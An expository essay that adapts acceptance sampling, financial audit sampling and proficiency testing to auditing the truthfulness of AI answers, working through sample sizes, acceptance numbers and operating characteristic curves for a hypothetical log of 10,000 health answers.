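# Acceptance sampling, financial audit sampling and proficiency testing as models for auditing AI truthfulness

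## What acceptance sampling, audit sampling and proficiency testing are

Acceptance sampling, audit sampling and proficiency testing are established ways of judging a large body of work by checking a small part of it. Manufacturers and their customers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a shipment. Financial auditors use audit sampling to decide how far they can rely on a company's books, and the bodies that license and accredit laboratories use proficiency testing to decide whether to trust a laboratory's results. In each practice, somebody decides beforehand how much to check and how much error to allow.

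Language models generate answers faster than anyone can read them, and some of those answers are false. Factory inspectors have worked for about a century on a similar problem, how to find out how many items are defective without checking every one. Their rules may or may not carry over to statements about, say, drug doses, because parts of those rules depend on the properties of manufactured items such as valves.

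### Acceptance sampling

Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 valves. The buyer's inspector draws a random sample of a fixed size, n, and counts the defective valves in it. If the count is no higher than an acceptance number, c, the buyer accepts the whole delivery. If it is higher, the buyer rejects the whole delivery, and someone has to sort all 5,000 valves or send them back. The decision applies to the lot, which is the defined collection of units accepted or rejected together. The inspector learns almost nothing about any particular valve outside the sample.

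Buyer and supplier agree in advance on an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst long-run error rate that still counts as satisfactory. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of its military standard, states that choosing an AQL gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit, though the limit is easy to misread as a permitted quota.

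Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out much of the theory of acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, for telephone equipment made in quantities too large to inspect piece by piece. It became government procedure during the Second World War. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three parallel lines of work in the 1940s: tables from Army Ordnance, tables from the Navy, and research by a statistical group at Columbia University. These were merged in 1950 as MIL-STD-105A. The 1963 revision, 105D, became the American standard ANSI Z1.4 in 1971 and, with minor changes, the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974.

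The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995) cancelled 105E on 27 February 1995 and referred future buyers to a non-government standard such as Z1.4. Fortini (2026), in *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling*, attributes the move to a federal policy of preferring voluntary industry standards to government ones, not to the statistics. The standards descended from 105E still use the same basic tables as 105D and 105E, though "acceptable quality level" has become "acceptance quality limit" and "defect" has become "nonconforming".

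The current international edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). ISO lists it as published in January, but Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, still described it in April as awaiting corrections before publication. He reports that it adds skip-lot inspection, under which some lots from a reliable supplier can go through unchecked. He also says the American standard Z1.4, last issued in 2003 and reaffirmed in 2018, is due for revision next.

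Acceptance sampling was never limited to hardware. In 1989 the Department of Defense listed "data or records" and "administrative procedures" among the things its sampling plans could be used to inspect, and ISO still includes both. A clerk checking a week of completed forms for errors would have been using the standard as intended. But the 1989 standard defines a defect as a departure from specified requirements. Forms usually come with such requirements, such as a date in a certain box or a figure that matches the invoice, whereas an AI-generated answer about whether two medicines interact has none. Someone has to establish the true answer before anyone can count the false ones, and acceptance sampling provides no way to do that.

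### Audit sampling

In audit sampling, an auditor applies a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account or class of transactions in order to judge the whole. This definition opens *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

An auditor may sample to estimate how much an account is misstated or to test whether a control worked. If the auditor samples every twentieth item of a thousand and finds those 50 items overstated by $3,000 in total, they can project an overstatement of $60,000 for the account and compare it with the largest misstatement that would be acceptable in the accounts. To test a control, such as a manager's approval of each payment before it goes out, the auditor counts deviations and compares their rate with a tolerable rate, the highest that would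 still support the planned conclusion. Checking answers for falsehoods looks much more like testing a control, because an answer either contains a falsehood or doesn't, and few falsehoods come with a dollar figure.

Auditors respond to a bad result less mechanically than a factory inspector, who sends the lot back. They revise their assessment of risk, test more, weigh the sample against other evidence, and in the most serious cases may decline to give the accounts a clean opinion. An inspector with an acceptance number of 2 rejects a lot after finding three defectives, whatever caused them, whereas the PCAOB expects auditors to inquire more widely after discovering fraud than after discovering an unintentional error. It also tells auditors to examine individually any item too important to leave to chance, and to sample only from the remainder.

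Financial auditing distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk, and an audit of truthfulness needs the same distinction. Sampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion because the auditor examined only some of the items. Nonsampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in the books will never reveal an unrecorded debt, however many customers reply. Similarly, a larger sample won't help a grader who cannot recognise a false statement about insulin.

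Accountants took statistical sampling from industry, but they were slow to adopt it. Tucker and Lordi (1997) trace the interest of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to dissatisfaction with traditional sampling and to the benefits other fields were already getting from statistical sampling. Some people also doubted that the traditional approach would survive a statistician's challenge in court. In 1962 an AICPA committee gave its opinion that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1981), known as SAS 39, set a full standard, which took effect for periods ending on or after 25 June 1983. When the PCAOB took over regulation of listed-company audits, it kept the AICPA's statements as they stood on 16 April 2003, including SAS 39, from which AS 2315 descends. The definition of audit sampling has not changed since 1981, but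 an amended paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Unlike the military tables, AS 2315 leaves the auditor free to sample without statistics at all, so long as professional judgment fills the gap.

### Proficiency testing

A proficiency test evaluates laboratories. An organiser prepares a batch of material, such as blood serum, establishes the true value of the quantity the laboratories will measure, and sends portions to many laboratories at once. Each laboratory analyses its portion and reports a number. The organiser scores the number by its distance from the established value, often as a z-score, which expresses that distance in standard deviations.

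A laboratory's permission to operate depends on its proficiency testing scores. In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest tests on human samples to enrol in an approved programme, and a laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to run the test it fails. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, similarly requires a laboratory to compare its performance with that of other laboratories where it can, usually through proficiency tests.

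Proficiency testing could be applied to generated text in two ways. An organiser could send the AI system questions with established answers, much like an AI benchmark. Or the organiser could send graders answers containing known falsehoods and see how many the graders catch. The second use is closer to the original practice, because the grader, like the laboratory, does the measuring.

### What an audit of truthfulness would be

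In a truthfulness audit, a grader (a person or another model) would check claims from an AI system's answers against evidence, as the basis for a verdict on the system. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contains the fullest early proposal for such an audit.

"Truthful AI" aims for a standard that outsiders could verify. A rule against lying would require knowing what the system believes, and for many systems it is unclear whether "belief" means anything. A rule against harmful falsehoods would require tracing each statement's effects through the world. The paper instead proposes a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. One way to test for negligence is to put other systems in the same position. Suppose an AI sales assistant claims that its hats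 block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim was negligent if nearly every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance.

Certifiers would use the standard to evaluate a system before release, and adjudicators would use it to rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. The proposal also allows for organisations that try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use and publish the results, much as consumer-protection bodies test products.

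Evans and colleagues note that if one input in a thousand produces a negligent falsehood, an evaluator needs thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, too many to grade by hand. The test inputs also have to resemble what real users ask, or a system could be truthful during certification but not afterwards. As a partial remedy, they suggest searching the first few hundred conversations after release, with the users' consent. This is effectively lot inspection, although they don't set an acceptance number. They also worry that political interests could capture whoever decides what counts as false, a risk that valve inspectors don't face.

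A practitioner's post from July 2026, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, also applied the factory rules of lots, AQLs and acceptance numbers to the work of AI agents, chiefly proposed changes to software. A lot might be the 500 summaries of customer-support tickets produced in one day. The AQL might be 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong decisions about refunds. When a sample fails, people review the rest of the batch instead of fixing only the faults they found. The post argues persuasively that a team that reviews "whatever looks important" cannot say what share of the output it checks, and would not notice if the error rate doubled.

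The post's claim that the mapping is "almost embarrassingly direct" is harder to accept for truthfulness. The post is about defects in general, and a wrong refund is wrong under a policy the company wrote itself, but nobody has that authority over what counts as correct health advice. Neither proposal is backed by a standards body, so neither binds anyone the way a purchase contract citing Z1.4 binds a supplier.

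### The running case and the two wrong verdicts

In a hypothetical case, an AI system answers 10,000 health questions in a week, and the operator logs every answer. The model version, standing instructions, tools, reference sources and randomness settings stay the same throughout. An auditor wants to judge the week's answers as a whole. For now the unit is the answer, and an answer is bad if it contains at least one falsehood, meaning a claim that the audit's grading rules classify as false, whatever the cause. This standard is blunter than negligence but easier to apply, because nobody has to work out what other systems would have answered.

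The auditor draws n answers at random and a grader checks them. Assume for the moment that the grader is always right. If a fraction p of the week's answers is bad, the chance of finding exactly k bad ones in the sample is very nearly the binomial probability

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the chance that the week passes is the sum of these terms from k = 0 up to the acceptance number c. "Very nearly", because the formula treats each draw as though the previous answer went back into the log. With a small sample from a large log this hardly matters. Nor does it matter here if the bad answers bunch around a few topics, since the random draw takes care of that.

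Let the auditor check 100 answers and pass the week if at most 2 are bad. If 1% of the answers are really bad, the week passes with probability 0.92. If 5% are bad, it passes with probability 0.12. (Exact calculation without replacement shifts both figures by about a tenth of a percentage point.)

Suppose everyone concerned regards 1% as good and 5% as bad. The plan fails a good week 8% of the time, which is the producer's risk, and passes a bad week 12% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. Tightening the rule to an acceptance number of 1 lowers the consumer's risk to about 4% but raises the producer's risk to about 26%. To lower both risks at once, the auditor has to check more answers.

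Financial auditors call these errors incorrect rejection and incorrect acceptance, and they treat incorrect acceptance as the more serious. According to the PCAOB, an incorrect rejection mostly wastes effort, because it prompts extra work that would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. An incorrect acceptance prompts no extra work, so the error is likely to stand. A factory's buyer at least helps settle the sampling plan, but in the health case the consumer's risk falls on someone asking about a rash, who has never heard of the audit.

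The same formula quantifies the warning about rare falsehoods. If one answer in a thousand is bad, a sample of 300, roughly the "first few hundred" conversations, has a 74% chance of containing no bad answers. Under the binomial formula, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires 2,995 answers. The formula is less accurate at that size because the sample is a large share of the log. If a week's 10,000 answers include exactly 10 bad ones, a sample of about 2,600 gives the same 95% chance, which is still more than a quarter of the log.

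## How ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 sets a sample size and an acceptance number

ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 is an American standard based on the military sampling tables, and an inspector can use it without knowing any statistics. The inspector uses the AQL, the inspection level and the number of units in the lot to look up a sample size n and an acceptance number c in two tables. For the 10,000 health answers at an AQL of 1%, the tables give n = 200 and c = 5. This result is easy to misread, because a week in which 3% of the answers are bad still passes almost half the time.

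### Reading n and c off the tables

The procedure starts with the AQL, which must come from a fixed list: 0.010%, 0.015%, 0.025%, 0.040%, 0.065%, 0.10% and so on, with each value roughly 1.6 times the one before. Choosing an AQL for health advice is a separate and hard problem. For now, this section uses 1.0%, the rate that everyone in the running case regarded as good.

The inspection level then determines how the sample size grows with the lot. Of the three general levels, the Department of Defense made level II the normal choice, with level I for cases that need less discrimination and level III for cases that need more. Four special levels, S-1 to S-4, are for inspectors who must keep samples very small and can tolerate large sampling risks. For a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 units, QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) lists samples of 80, 200 and 315 at the general levels and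 5, 8, 20 and 32 at the special ones.

The first table gives a code letter rather than a sample size. NIST explains that inspectors may draw one sample or several in stages, and the letter leads to the right sizes in either case. For a lot of 10,000 at Level II, the letter is L, which means 200 units in a single sample. The buyers' guide *What Does AQL Mean?* works through the same lot class and gets the same letter and sample size.

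The inspector then finds row L and column 1.0 in the second table and reads off the acceptance number, 5. A reader without the table can check this figure against a neighbouring plan. Sample sizes and AQLs both change by a factor of about 1.6 per step, so moving to the next larger sample and the next stricter AQL leaves the expected number of bad units nearly unchanged, and the acceptance number stays the same. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plan for letter K at an AQL of 1.5% as 125 units with an acceptance number of 5. At the AQL, an inspector would expect 1.9 bad units in that sample and 2 in the sample of 200.

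Some cells of the second table hold an arrow to another letter instead of a plan, and the inspector must then use that letter's sample size as well as its acceptance number. As a result, a stricter AQL can lead to a smaller sample. If the auditor of the health answers asks for an AQL of 0.10% instead of 1.0%, the arrow leads from L back to K, which has a smaller sample of 125 answers and an acceptance number of zero. A week with 1% bad answers, ten times the new AQL, would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

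### The operating characteristic curve

The auditor needs the operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the probability of passing against the true error rate, to see how well the plan distinguishes a good week from a bad one. The sample size of 200 and the acceptance number of 5 don't show this by themselves.

The binomial formula would do, but the Poisson approximation is easier to work by hand and makes it plainer what matters. Write λ = np for the number of bad answers the auditor should expect in the sample. Putting p = λ/n into the binomial probability of exactly k bad answers, and regrouping, gives

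$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=\frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{n^k}\cdot\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\cdot\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

When n is large and k small, the first fraction is close to 1 (for n = 200 and k = 5 it is 0.95). When p is small as well, the last factor is close to $e^{-\lambda}$. Adding up the terms from zero to c gives the probability of passing:

$$P_a(p)\approx e^{-np}\sum_{k=0}^{c}\frac{(np)^k}{k!}$$

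If 3% of a week's answers are bad, then np = 6, the sum is 1 + 6 + 18 + 36 + 54 + 64.8 = 179.8, and $e^{-6}$ is 0.00248, so the week passes with probability 0.45. Repeating the calculation at other rates gives the rest of the curve.

| True share of bad answers | Bad answers expected in 200 | Chance that the week passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2 | 98% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 92% |
| 2% | 4 | 79% |
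| 3% | 6 | 45% |
| 4% | 8 | 19% |
| 4.6% | 9.2 | 10% |
| 5% | 10 | 7% |
| 6% | 12 | 2% |

The Department of Defense used the Poisson formula to draw its own curves for samples larger than 80. For smaller samples, it used the binomial formula at AQLs up to 10%. An exact calculation for a sample of 200 answers out of 10,000 changes the figures here by less than one percentage point.

This plan requires grading twice as many answers as the earlier one, which allowed 2 bad answers in 100. It lowers the producer's risk from 8% to about 2% when 1% of answers are bad, and the consumer's risk from 12% to about 7% when 5% are bad.

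### What a pass at AQL 1% means

A health chatbot can pass at AQL 1% even when more than 1% of its answers are false, though a member of the public who reads that it "passed at AQL 1%" will probably assume otherwise. In the table, a week with 200 bad answers among its 10,000 passes about four times in five, and a week with 300 passes nearly half the time. A week can pass even when the error rate in the sample is above the AQL. The plan accepts five bad answers in a sample of 200, which is 2.5% and gives a natural estimate of 250 bad answers in the whole log.

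The pass rate also doesn't show what share of the passed weeks were bad, because that depends on how often bad weeks occur. If half of an operator's weeks had 1% bad answers and half had 3%, about 31% of the weeks that passed would have had 3% bad answers.

According to NIST, the producer wants lots at the AQL to pass with high probability, while the consumer separately specifies a much higher defect rate at which lots should rarely pass. Z1.4 takes the AQL as its input, and the resulting sample size n and acceptance number c determine the defect rate at which lots rarely pass. For the health answers, that rate is 4.6% if "rarely" means one time in ten.

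Plans that share an AQL can differ greatly in how often they accept a bad lot. For a lot of 51 to 90 answers, an AQL of 1.0% calls for a sample of 13 with no bad answers allowed. That plan accepts a lot with 5% bad answers about half the time, while the plan with a sample of 200 accepts such a lot 7% of the time. Operators using either plan could advertise the same AQL. The Department of Defense warned users that the AQL alone does not determine the chances of accepting or rejecting an individual lot, and referred them to the OC curve. ISO replaced the individual curves in its 2026 edition with instructions for calculating them in an annex, though it kept tables of the consumer's risk, so a user who looks up only n and c may never see a curve.

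The designers worked from the producer's side because they expected lots to keep coming. ASTM's *Sampling a Stream of Product by Attributes Indexed by AQL* (2009), which preserves most of the 1989 military text, ties the AQL to the average over a continuing series of lots. The 1999 international text, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), describes the purpose as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier by rejecting lots. For that purpose, the plan for the health answers does rather well. An operator stuck at 3% has a 4% chance of passing four weeks in a row, but a failure in the third week doesn't help people who asked about a rash in the first.

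To protect the consumer when auditing a single lot, the auditor sets a limiting quality in advance. This is an error rate bad enough that a lot with it should rarely pass. The chance that such a lot passes is the consumer's risk, usually set at 10% or 5%. Under ASTM's procedure, the auditor sets the AQL as before, chooses a limiting quality and a consumer's risk, and goes down the AQL column of a separate table to the first plan whose limiting quality is at or below the chosen one. The search doesn't use the lot size.

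If the auditor of the health answers wants at most a 10% risk of passing a week in which 5% of answers are bad, letter L is enough, because its limiting quality is 4.6%. If the limit is 3%, the auditor needs a larger sample. In the AQL 1.0% column, the limiting quality is 3.7% at letter M (315 answers), 3.1% at N (500) and 2.5% at P (800), so the auditor has to grade 800 answers and allow 14 bad ones. Direct calculation shows that 393 answers with an acceptance number of 7 would be enough. That plan passes a week with 1% bad answers 95% of the time and a week with 3% at most 10% of the time. The tables don't include it because they offer only a few sample sizes, which made sense when inspectors had to carry a printed book but is unnecessary with a computer.

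If the week's log passes under either plan, the operator can publish the claim that a log with 3% bad answers would have had at most a one-in-ten chance of passing.

### Why lot size hardly matters

The Poisson formula includes the sample size, the error rate and the acceptance number, but not the lot size. Many people find this hard to believe, because 200 answers out of a million feel like much weaker evidence than 200 out of a thousand.

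If the sample size stays at 200 and the acceptance number at 5, a larger log with the same share of bad answers is very slightly more likely to pass. When 3% of the answers are bad, an exact calculation gives a pass probability of 42.5% for a log of 1,000 answers, 44.2% for 10,000 and 44.3% for a million. The difference between the smallest and largest logs is under two percentage points, even though the auditor reads a fifth of the smallest.

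Sampling a fixed share of each lot gives much weaker protection on small lots than on large ones, though the belief that samples should be set this way was once common in industry. *Statistical Quality Control*, an older textbook, gives an example in which 4% of the pieces are defective and an inspector takes a 10% sample, accepting the lot only if every sampled piece is good. A lot of 50 then passes 81% of the time, a lot of 100 passes 65%, a lot of 200 passes 42%, and a lot of 1,000 less than 2%. A supplier could therefore get more poor parts accepted by delivering them in smaller lots. An operator who promised to have "1% of all answers" checked would be making the same mistake, because the check would protect its busiest service well and a small one hardly at all.

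An auditor needs a larger sample to tell a good error rate from a bad one when the two rates are closer together or when errors are rarer. By the Poisson formula, the plans below are the smallest that pass a lot with the good rate at least 95% of the time and a lot with the bad rate at most 10% of the time.

| Rate that should pass | Rate that should fail | Sample size | Acceptance number |
|---|---|---|---|
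| 1% | 5% | 134 | 3 |
| 1% | 3% | 393 | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,238 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,337 | 3 |

Lowering the bad rate from 5% to 2% multiplies the sample size by nine. The last row has the same fivefold gap between rates as the first, but its rates are ten times lower and it needs ten times the sample, because the formula depends only on np, the product of the sample size and the rate. (For a log of 10,000, the two largest samples could be slightly smaller, since each is more than a tenth of the log.) *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the same sample size of 134 and acceptance number of 3 for a lot of 1,000. It also shows the effect of narrowing the gap for a lot of 500, where lowering the bad rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 to 226, with the good rate held at 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%.

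Z1.4 nevertheless requires larger samples for larger lots. At level II, QCADVISOR lists a sample of 200 units for a lot of 10,000, 315 for lots starting at 10,001, 500 at 35,001, 800 at 150,001 and 1,250 for any lot above 500,000, however large. The running case, with 10,000 answers a week, is at the top of its size band. One more answer would require the auditor to grade 315 answers instead of 200, and would lower the chance that a week with 3% bad answers passes from 45% to 27%.

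The economic argument for taking larger samples from larger shipments is that a wrong verdict costs more and inspection costs less per unit, so a more discriminating test is worth the money. This argument uses the number of units as a stand-in for how serious a mistake would be. That is reasonable for valves of one type but not for health answers, since a few hundred answers about insulin doses may be more dangerous than 100,000 about how to sleep better.

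The rule also gives the operator a way to influence the sample size through the choice of lot. The table requires 125 answers a day, or 875 over the week, if the auditor treats each day's roughly 1,430 answers as a separate lot. Treating the week as one lot reduces the total to 200, even though the configuration and the answers are the same.

The formula doesn't include lot size, which helps anyone auditing a popular AI system. The largest level II sample is 1,250 answers, with an acceptance number of 21 at an AQL of 1.0%. Under this plan, a log passes 99% of the time if 1% of its answers are defective, 25% of the time if 2% are, and less than 1% of the time if 3% are. Those figures hold for a log of any size above half a million answers, so traffic can grow a hundredfold from there without auditors having to grade more answers.

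### Plans that allow no bad units

With an acceptance number of 5, an auditor can find five false health answers and still give a pass. Some buyers have refused to accept a rule like this even for hardware.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) sets every acceptance number for sampling by attributes at zero. The buyer specifies a verification level instead of an AQL, and this level and a lot-size letter determine the sample. A single nonconforming unit is enough to withhold acceptance and start corrective action. The department wanted its suppliers to move from catching defects by AQL inspection to preventing them through process control. *Attribute Sampling Plans* argues from the buyer's side that an organisation committed to continuous improvement would not want a plan with a non-zero level of defects built into it.

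Zero-acceptance plans also need smaller samples. With c = 0, the chance of passing simplifies to $e^{-np}$, and 50 answers are enough to match the 4.6% limiting quality of the 200-answer plan. However, the 50-answer plan is more likely to reject a lot with an acceptable error rate.

| True share of bad answers | n = 200, c = 5 | n = 50, c = 0 | n = 200, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
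| 0.5% | 99.9% | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | 98% | 61% | 14% |
| 2% | 79% | 37% | 2% |
| 3% | 45% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 7% | 8% | under 0.1% |

If the auditor samples 50 answers and allows no bad ones, a week at the agreed 1% rate of bad answers fails 39% of the time. This is a bad test if the parties regard 1% as satisfactory, because satisfactory weeks fail so often that a failure is weak evidence of a problem. The failures are justified if the parties regard no falsehood as satisfactory. Keeping the sample at 200 and allowing no bad answers makes the plan very strict, since an operator then needs fewer than three bad answers per 10,000 to pass 95% of the time.

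Zero-acceptance plans can also encourage false confidence. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes their early popularity to the "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. In its example, a plan samples 5 items from each lot of 50, and production is 4% defective. The plan rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted lots are still 3.6% defective, only slightly better than before inspection. Similarly, a log with 460 bad answers would produce a sample of 50 clean health answers about one time in ten.

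An acceptance number of zero is harder to use for text than for valves, for two reasons. First, graders make mistakes. With a sample of 200 answers, a grader who wrongly marks 1% of true answers as false would reject 87% of weeks with no false answers. Second, a rejection is hard to act on. ASTM's guide to sampling on the MIL-STD-1916 pattern excludes cases where screening the product is not feasible. Screening 10,000 answers for falsehoods is slow and expensive, and users have already read them by then.

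A positive acceptance number with a stated limiting quality therefore seems better for the overall error rate. An acceptance number of zero makes more sense for a narrow class of falsehoods so dangerous that a single example should trigger an investigation, whatever the rate.

### Where the standard stops

The Department of Defense limited its plans to AQLs of 0.01% or higher and called the plans unsuitable where suppliers could reach defect rates of a few parts per million. In the running case, 0.01% is one bad answer in the week. At that AQL, the auditor samples 1,250 answers and accepts the log only if none are bad, yet a log with 0.18% bad answers, 18 times the AQL, still passes 10% of the time. Neither the tables nor a random sample of any practical size would help an auditor find a fatal overdose recommendation that turns up once in 100,000 answers.

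The requirement of a continuing series is at least as restrictive. ISO intends its version for a series of lots from one producer using one production process, and the user has to apply it separately to each process. Much of the protection comes from the series, because a run of failures moves the supplier onto a tighter plan. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates the effect for lots of 151 to 280 units at AQL 1.0%. The starting plan samples 50 units and allows one bad unit. Used alone, it passes a lot with about 7.6% bad units 10% of the time. With switching between plans, the share of bad units at which a lot passes 10% of the time falls to 2.85% over the long run, and a single fixed plan would need a sample of 233 units to match that. An auditor who applies the starting plan to one week of answers, without the switching rules, gets only the weaker protection.

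### Which parts of the size rule survive for text

The arithmetic applies in full if the auditor draws at random and the grader is right. *Attribute Sampling Plans* distinguishes two kinds of OC curve. A Type A curve describes one finished lot, and its only source of chance is the draw, so it applies to text as well as to manufactured parts. A Type B curve describes the process that produced the lot, and it assumes that each new unit has the same chance of being bad. For the health log the two curves are nearly the same, but they support different claims. The Type A curve supports a verdict on the 10,000 answers already in the log. A verdict on what the same configuration will say next week requires the Type B curve and the assumption that people will keep asking the same sort of question.

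The rest is convention. Level II is the default inspection level, 200 is one of the standard's fixed sample sizes, and 10,000 is a somewhat arbitrary boundary between lot-size ranges. Samples grow with the lot because of a judgment about the consequences of mistakes in manufacturing, and nobody has made that judgment for generated text. An auditor of the health answers would do better to pick the two rates first, calculate n and c from them, and keep the same plan even in a week when 30,000 people ask questions.

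## How financial auditors set a sample size

Financial auditors first set the highest error rate they could accept. They then choose a sample large enough that, if the population had that rate, the sample would rarely be free of errors. These samples often have only 22 to 59 items because auditors accept error rates of 5% to 10% in this kind of test. Auditing an AI's health answers by the same method, with a maximum rate of 1%, would require a sample of 299 answers, none of them bad.

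### A test of controls

A test of controls checks whether staff followed a procedure meant to keep errors out of the books. In an example from the AICPA's 1983 guide to SAS 39, a company requires a "Paid" stamp on every paid invoice. The auditor draws a sample of paid invoices and counts each one without a stamp as a deviation, regardless of the invoice amount. The guide rejects vaguer definitions, such as "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents", because the company never prescribed "effective cancellation". The definition of a bad health answer should be about as concrete as a missing stamp, or two graders will count differently.

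The PCAOB bases the sample size on the rate of deviations the auditor will tolerate, the auditor's estimate of the actual rate, and the risk the auditor will accept of judging the control more reliable than it is. For auditors who quantify that risk, the PCAOB suggests 5% to 10%.

The AICPA guide shows how much each input matters. An auditor who tolerates 5%, expects about 1% and allows a 5% risk needs 93 items. Changing one input at a time gives these sizes:

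| Change to the plan | Sample size |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| Allow a 10% risk | 77 |
| Allow a 1% risk | 165 |
| Tolerate 10% | 46 |
| Tolerate 4% | 156 |
| Expect no deviations | 59 |
| Expect 3% | 361 |

Auditors don't use population size to set the sample size. The guide gives a sample of 87 items for a population of 500 and 93 for a population of 100,000. Because the difference is small, auditors never adopted Z1.4's practice of raising the sample size in steps as the lot grows.

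According to the AICPA guide, auditors can use the expected deviation rate to limit the risk of rejecting a control that works. An auditor who expects a rate of 3% and tolerates 5% needs a sample of 361 items to tell those rates apart. If the auditor expects no deviations, 59 items are enough, because a sample of that size would probably expose a rate of 5%. However, with the smaller sample, a control with a few harmless deviations will often fail.

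### The formula for a clean sample

The sample size for an auditor who expects no deviations comes from a short calculation. If a fraction p of the items deviates, a random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n draws are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The auditor wants this probability to be no higher than the allowed risk r when p equals the tolerable rate T:

$$(1-T)^n\le r$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-T)\le\ln r$. Since $\ln(1-T)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

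$$n\ge\frac{\ln r}{\ln(1-T)}$$

With T = 5% and r = 5%, the right-hand side is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. Auditors often state the risk as a confidence level, which is one minus the risk.

| Tolerable rate | Confidence | Formula | Sample size, no deviations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 21.9 | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 298.1 | 299 |
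| 0.1% | 95% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

When the tolerable rate T is small, ln(1 − T) is close to −T, and −ln 0.05 is close to 3, so the sample size at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by T. The 2,995 in the last row matches the earlier figure for catching a one-in-a-thousand falsehood because the two calculations are the same.

The tables in the AICPA guide start at a tolerable rate of 2%. According to a footnote, samples as large as 234 or 361 are included for illustration, not because such a test would be worth its cost. An auditor who wants a tolerable rate of 1% for health answers is therefore outside the range accountants had in mind. The same calculation still works at 1%, but the larger samples it requires are expensive.

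### One deviation in sixty

Auditors also have to interpret any deviations they find in a sample. In a PCAOB example, the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation, which is a common result when the true rate is 1% or 2%.

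If the true deviation rate is 5%, the binomial formula gives a probability of $0.95^{60}$, or 0.046, that a sample of 60 contains no deviations. The probability of exactly one deviation is $60\times0.05\times0.95^{59}$, or 0.145. So an auditor who accepts a sample with at most one deviation has a risk of about 19% of accepting a control that deviates 5% of the time. The last column below gives the upper limits from the AICPA guide, which are the highest true rates that the auditor can't rule out at a 5% risk.

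| Deviations found in 60 | Rate in the sample | Chance of finding so few if the true rate is 5% | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 19% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 42% | 10.2% |

A risk of 19% is about twice the top of the PCAOB's suggested range, so judged by that range alone, a sample with one deviation fails. The standard leaves the decision to professional judgment, and an auditor with good evidence from other sources might still accept the control. To allow for one deviation at a 5% risk, an auditor needs to plan for 93 items from the start.

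Two deviations give a sample rate of 3.3%, which is below the tolerable 5%. The auditor still can't rely on the control, because auditors add an allowance for the chance that the true rate is higher than the sample rate. The acceptance number in Z1.4 instead allows for the chance that a good lot produces a bad sample, so the inspector accepts a lot when 2.5% of the sample is bad, even though the AQL is 1%.

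Under PCAOB rules, an item that the auditor can't examine, for instance because a document is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation if no other suitable procedure is available. An audit of health answers would also need a rule for claims that a grader can neither confirm nor refute. Counting them as errors would make a test that allows no errors much harder to pass. If 2% of the answers were uncheckable and all the rest were true, the AI would still fail a 59-answer test 70% of the time.

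### What the large firms do

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) summarises for practitioners the best survey of firms' actual policies, which covered the Big Four and two other international firms. Each firm's national sampling experts answered open-ended questions. Five firms gave figures for tests of controls. Most used a confidence level of 90% or 95%, though one went as low as 60% for some work. Tolerable deviation rates ranged from 5% to 10%, and the firms typically planned for no deviations.

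Christensen and colleagues use these inputs to calculate sample sizes of 22 to 59. The ends of that range are the first two sizes in the table of clean samples. The range excludes the firm that sometimes accepts 60% confidence, for which the formula gives a sample of nine at a tolerable rate of 10%.

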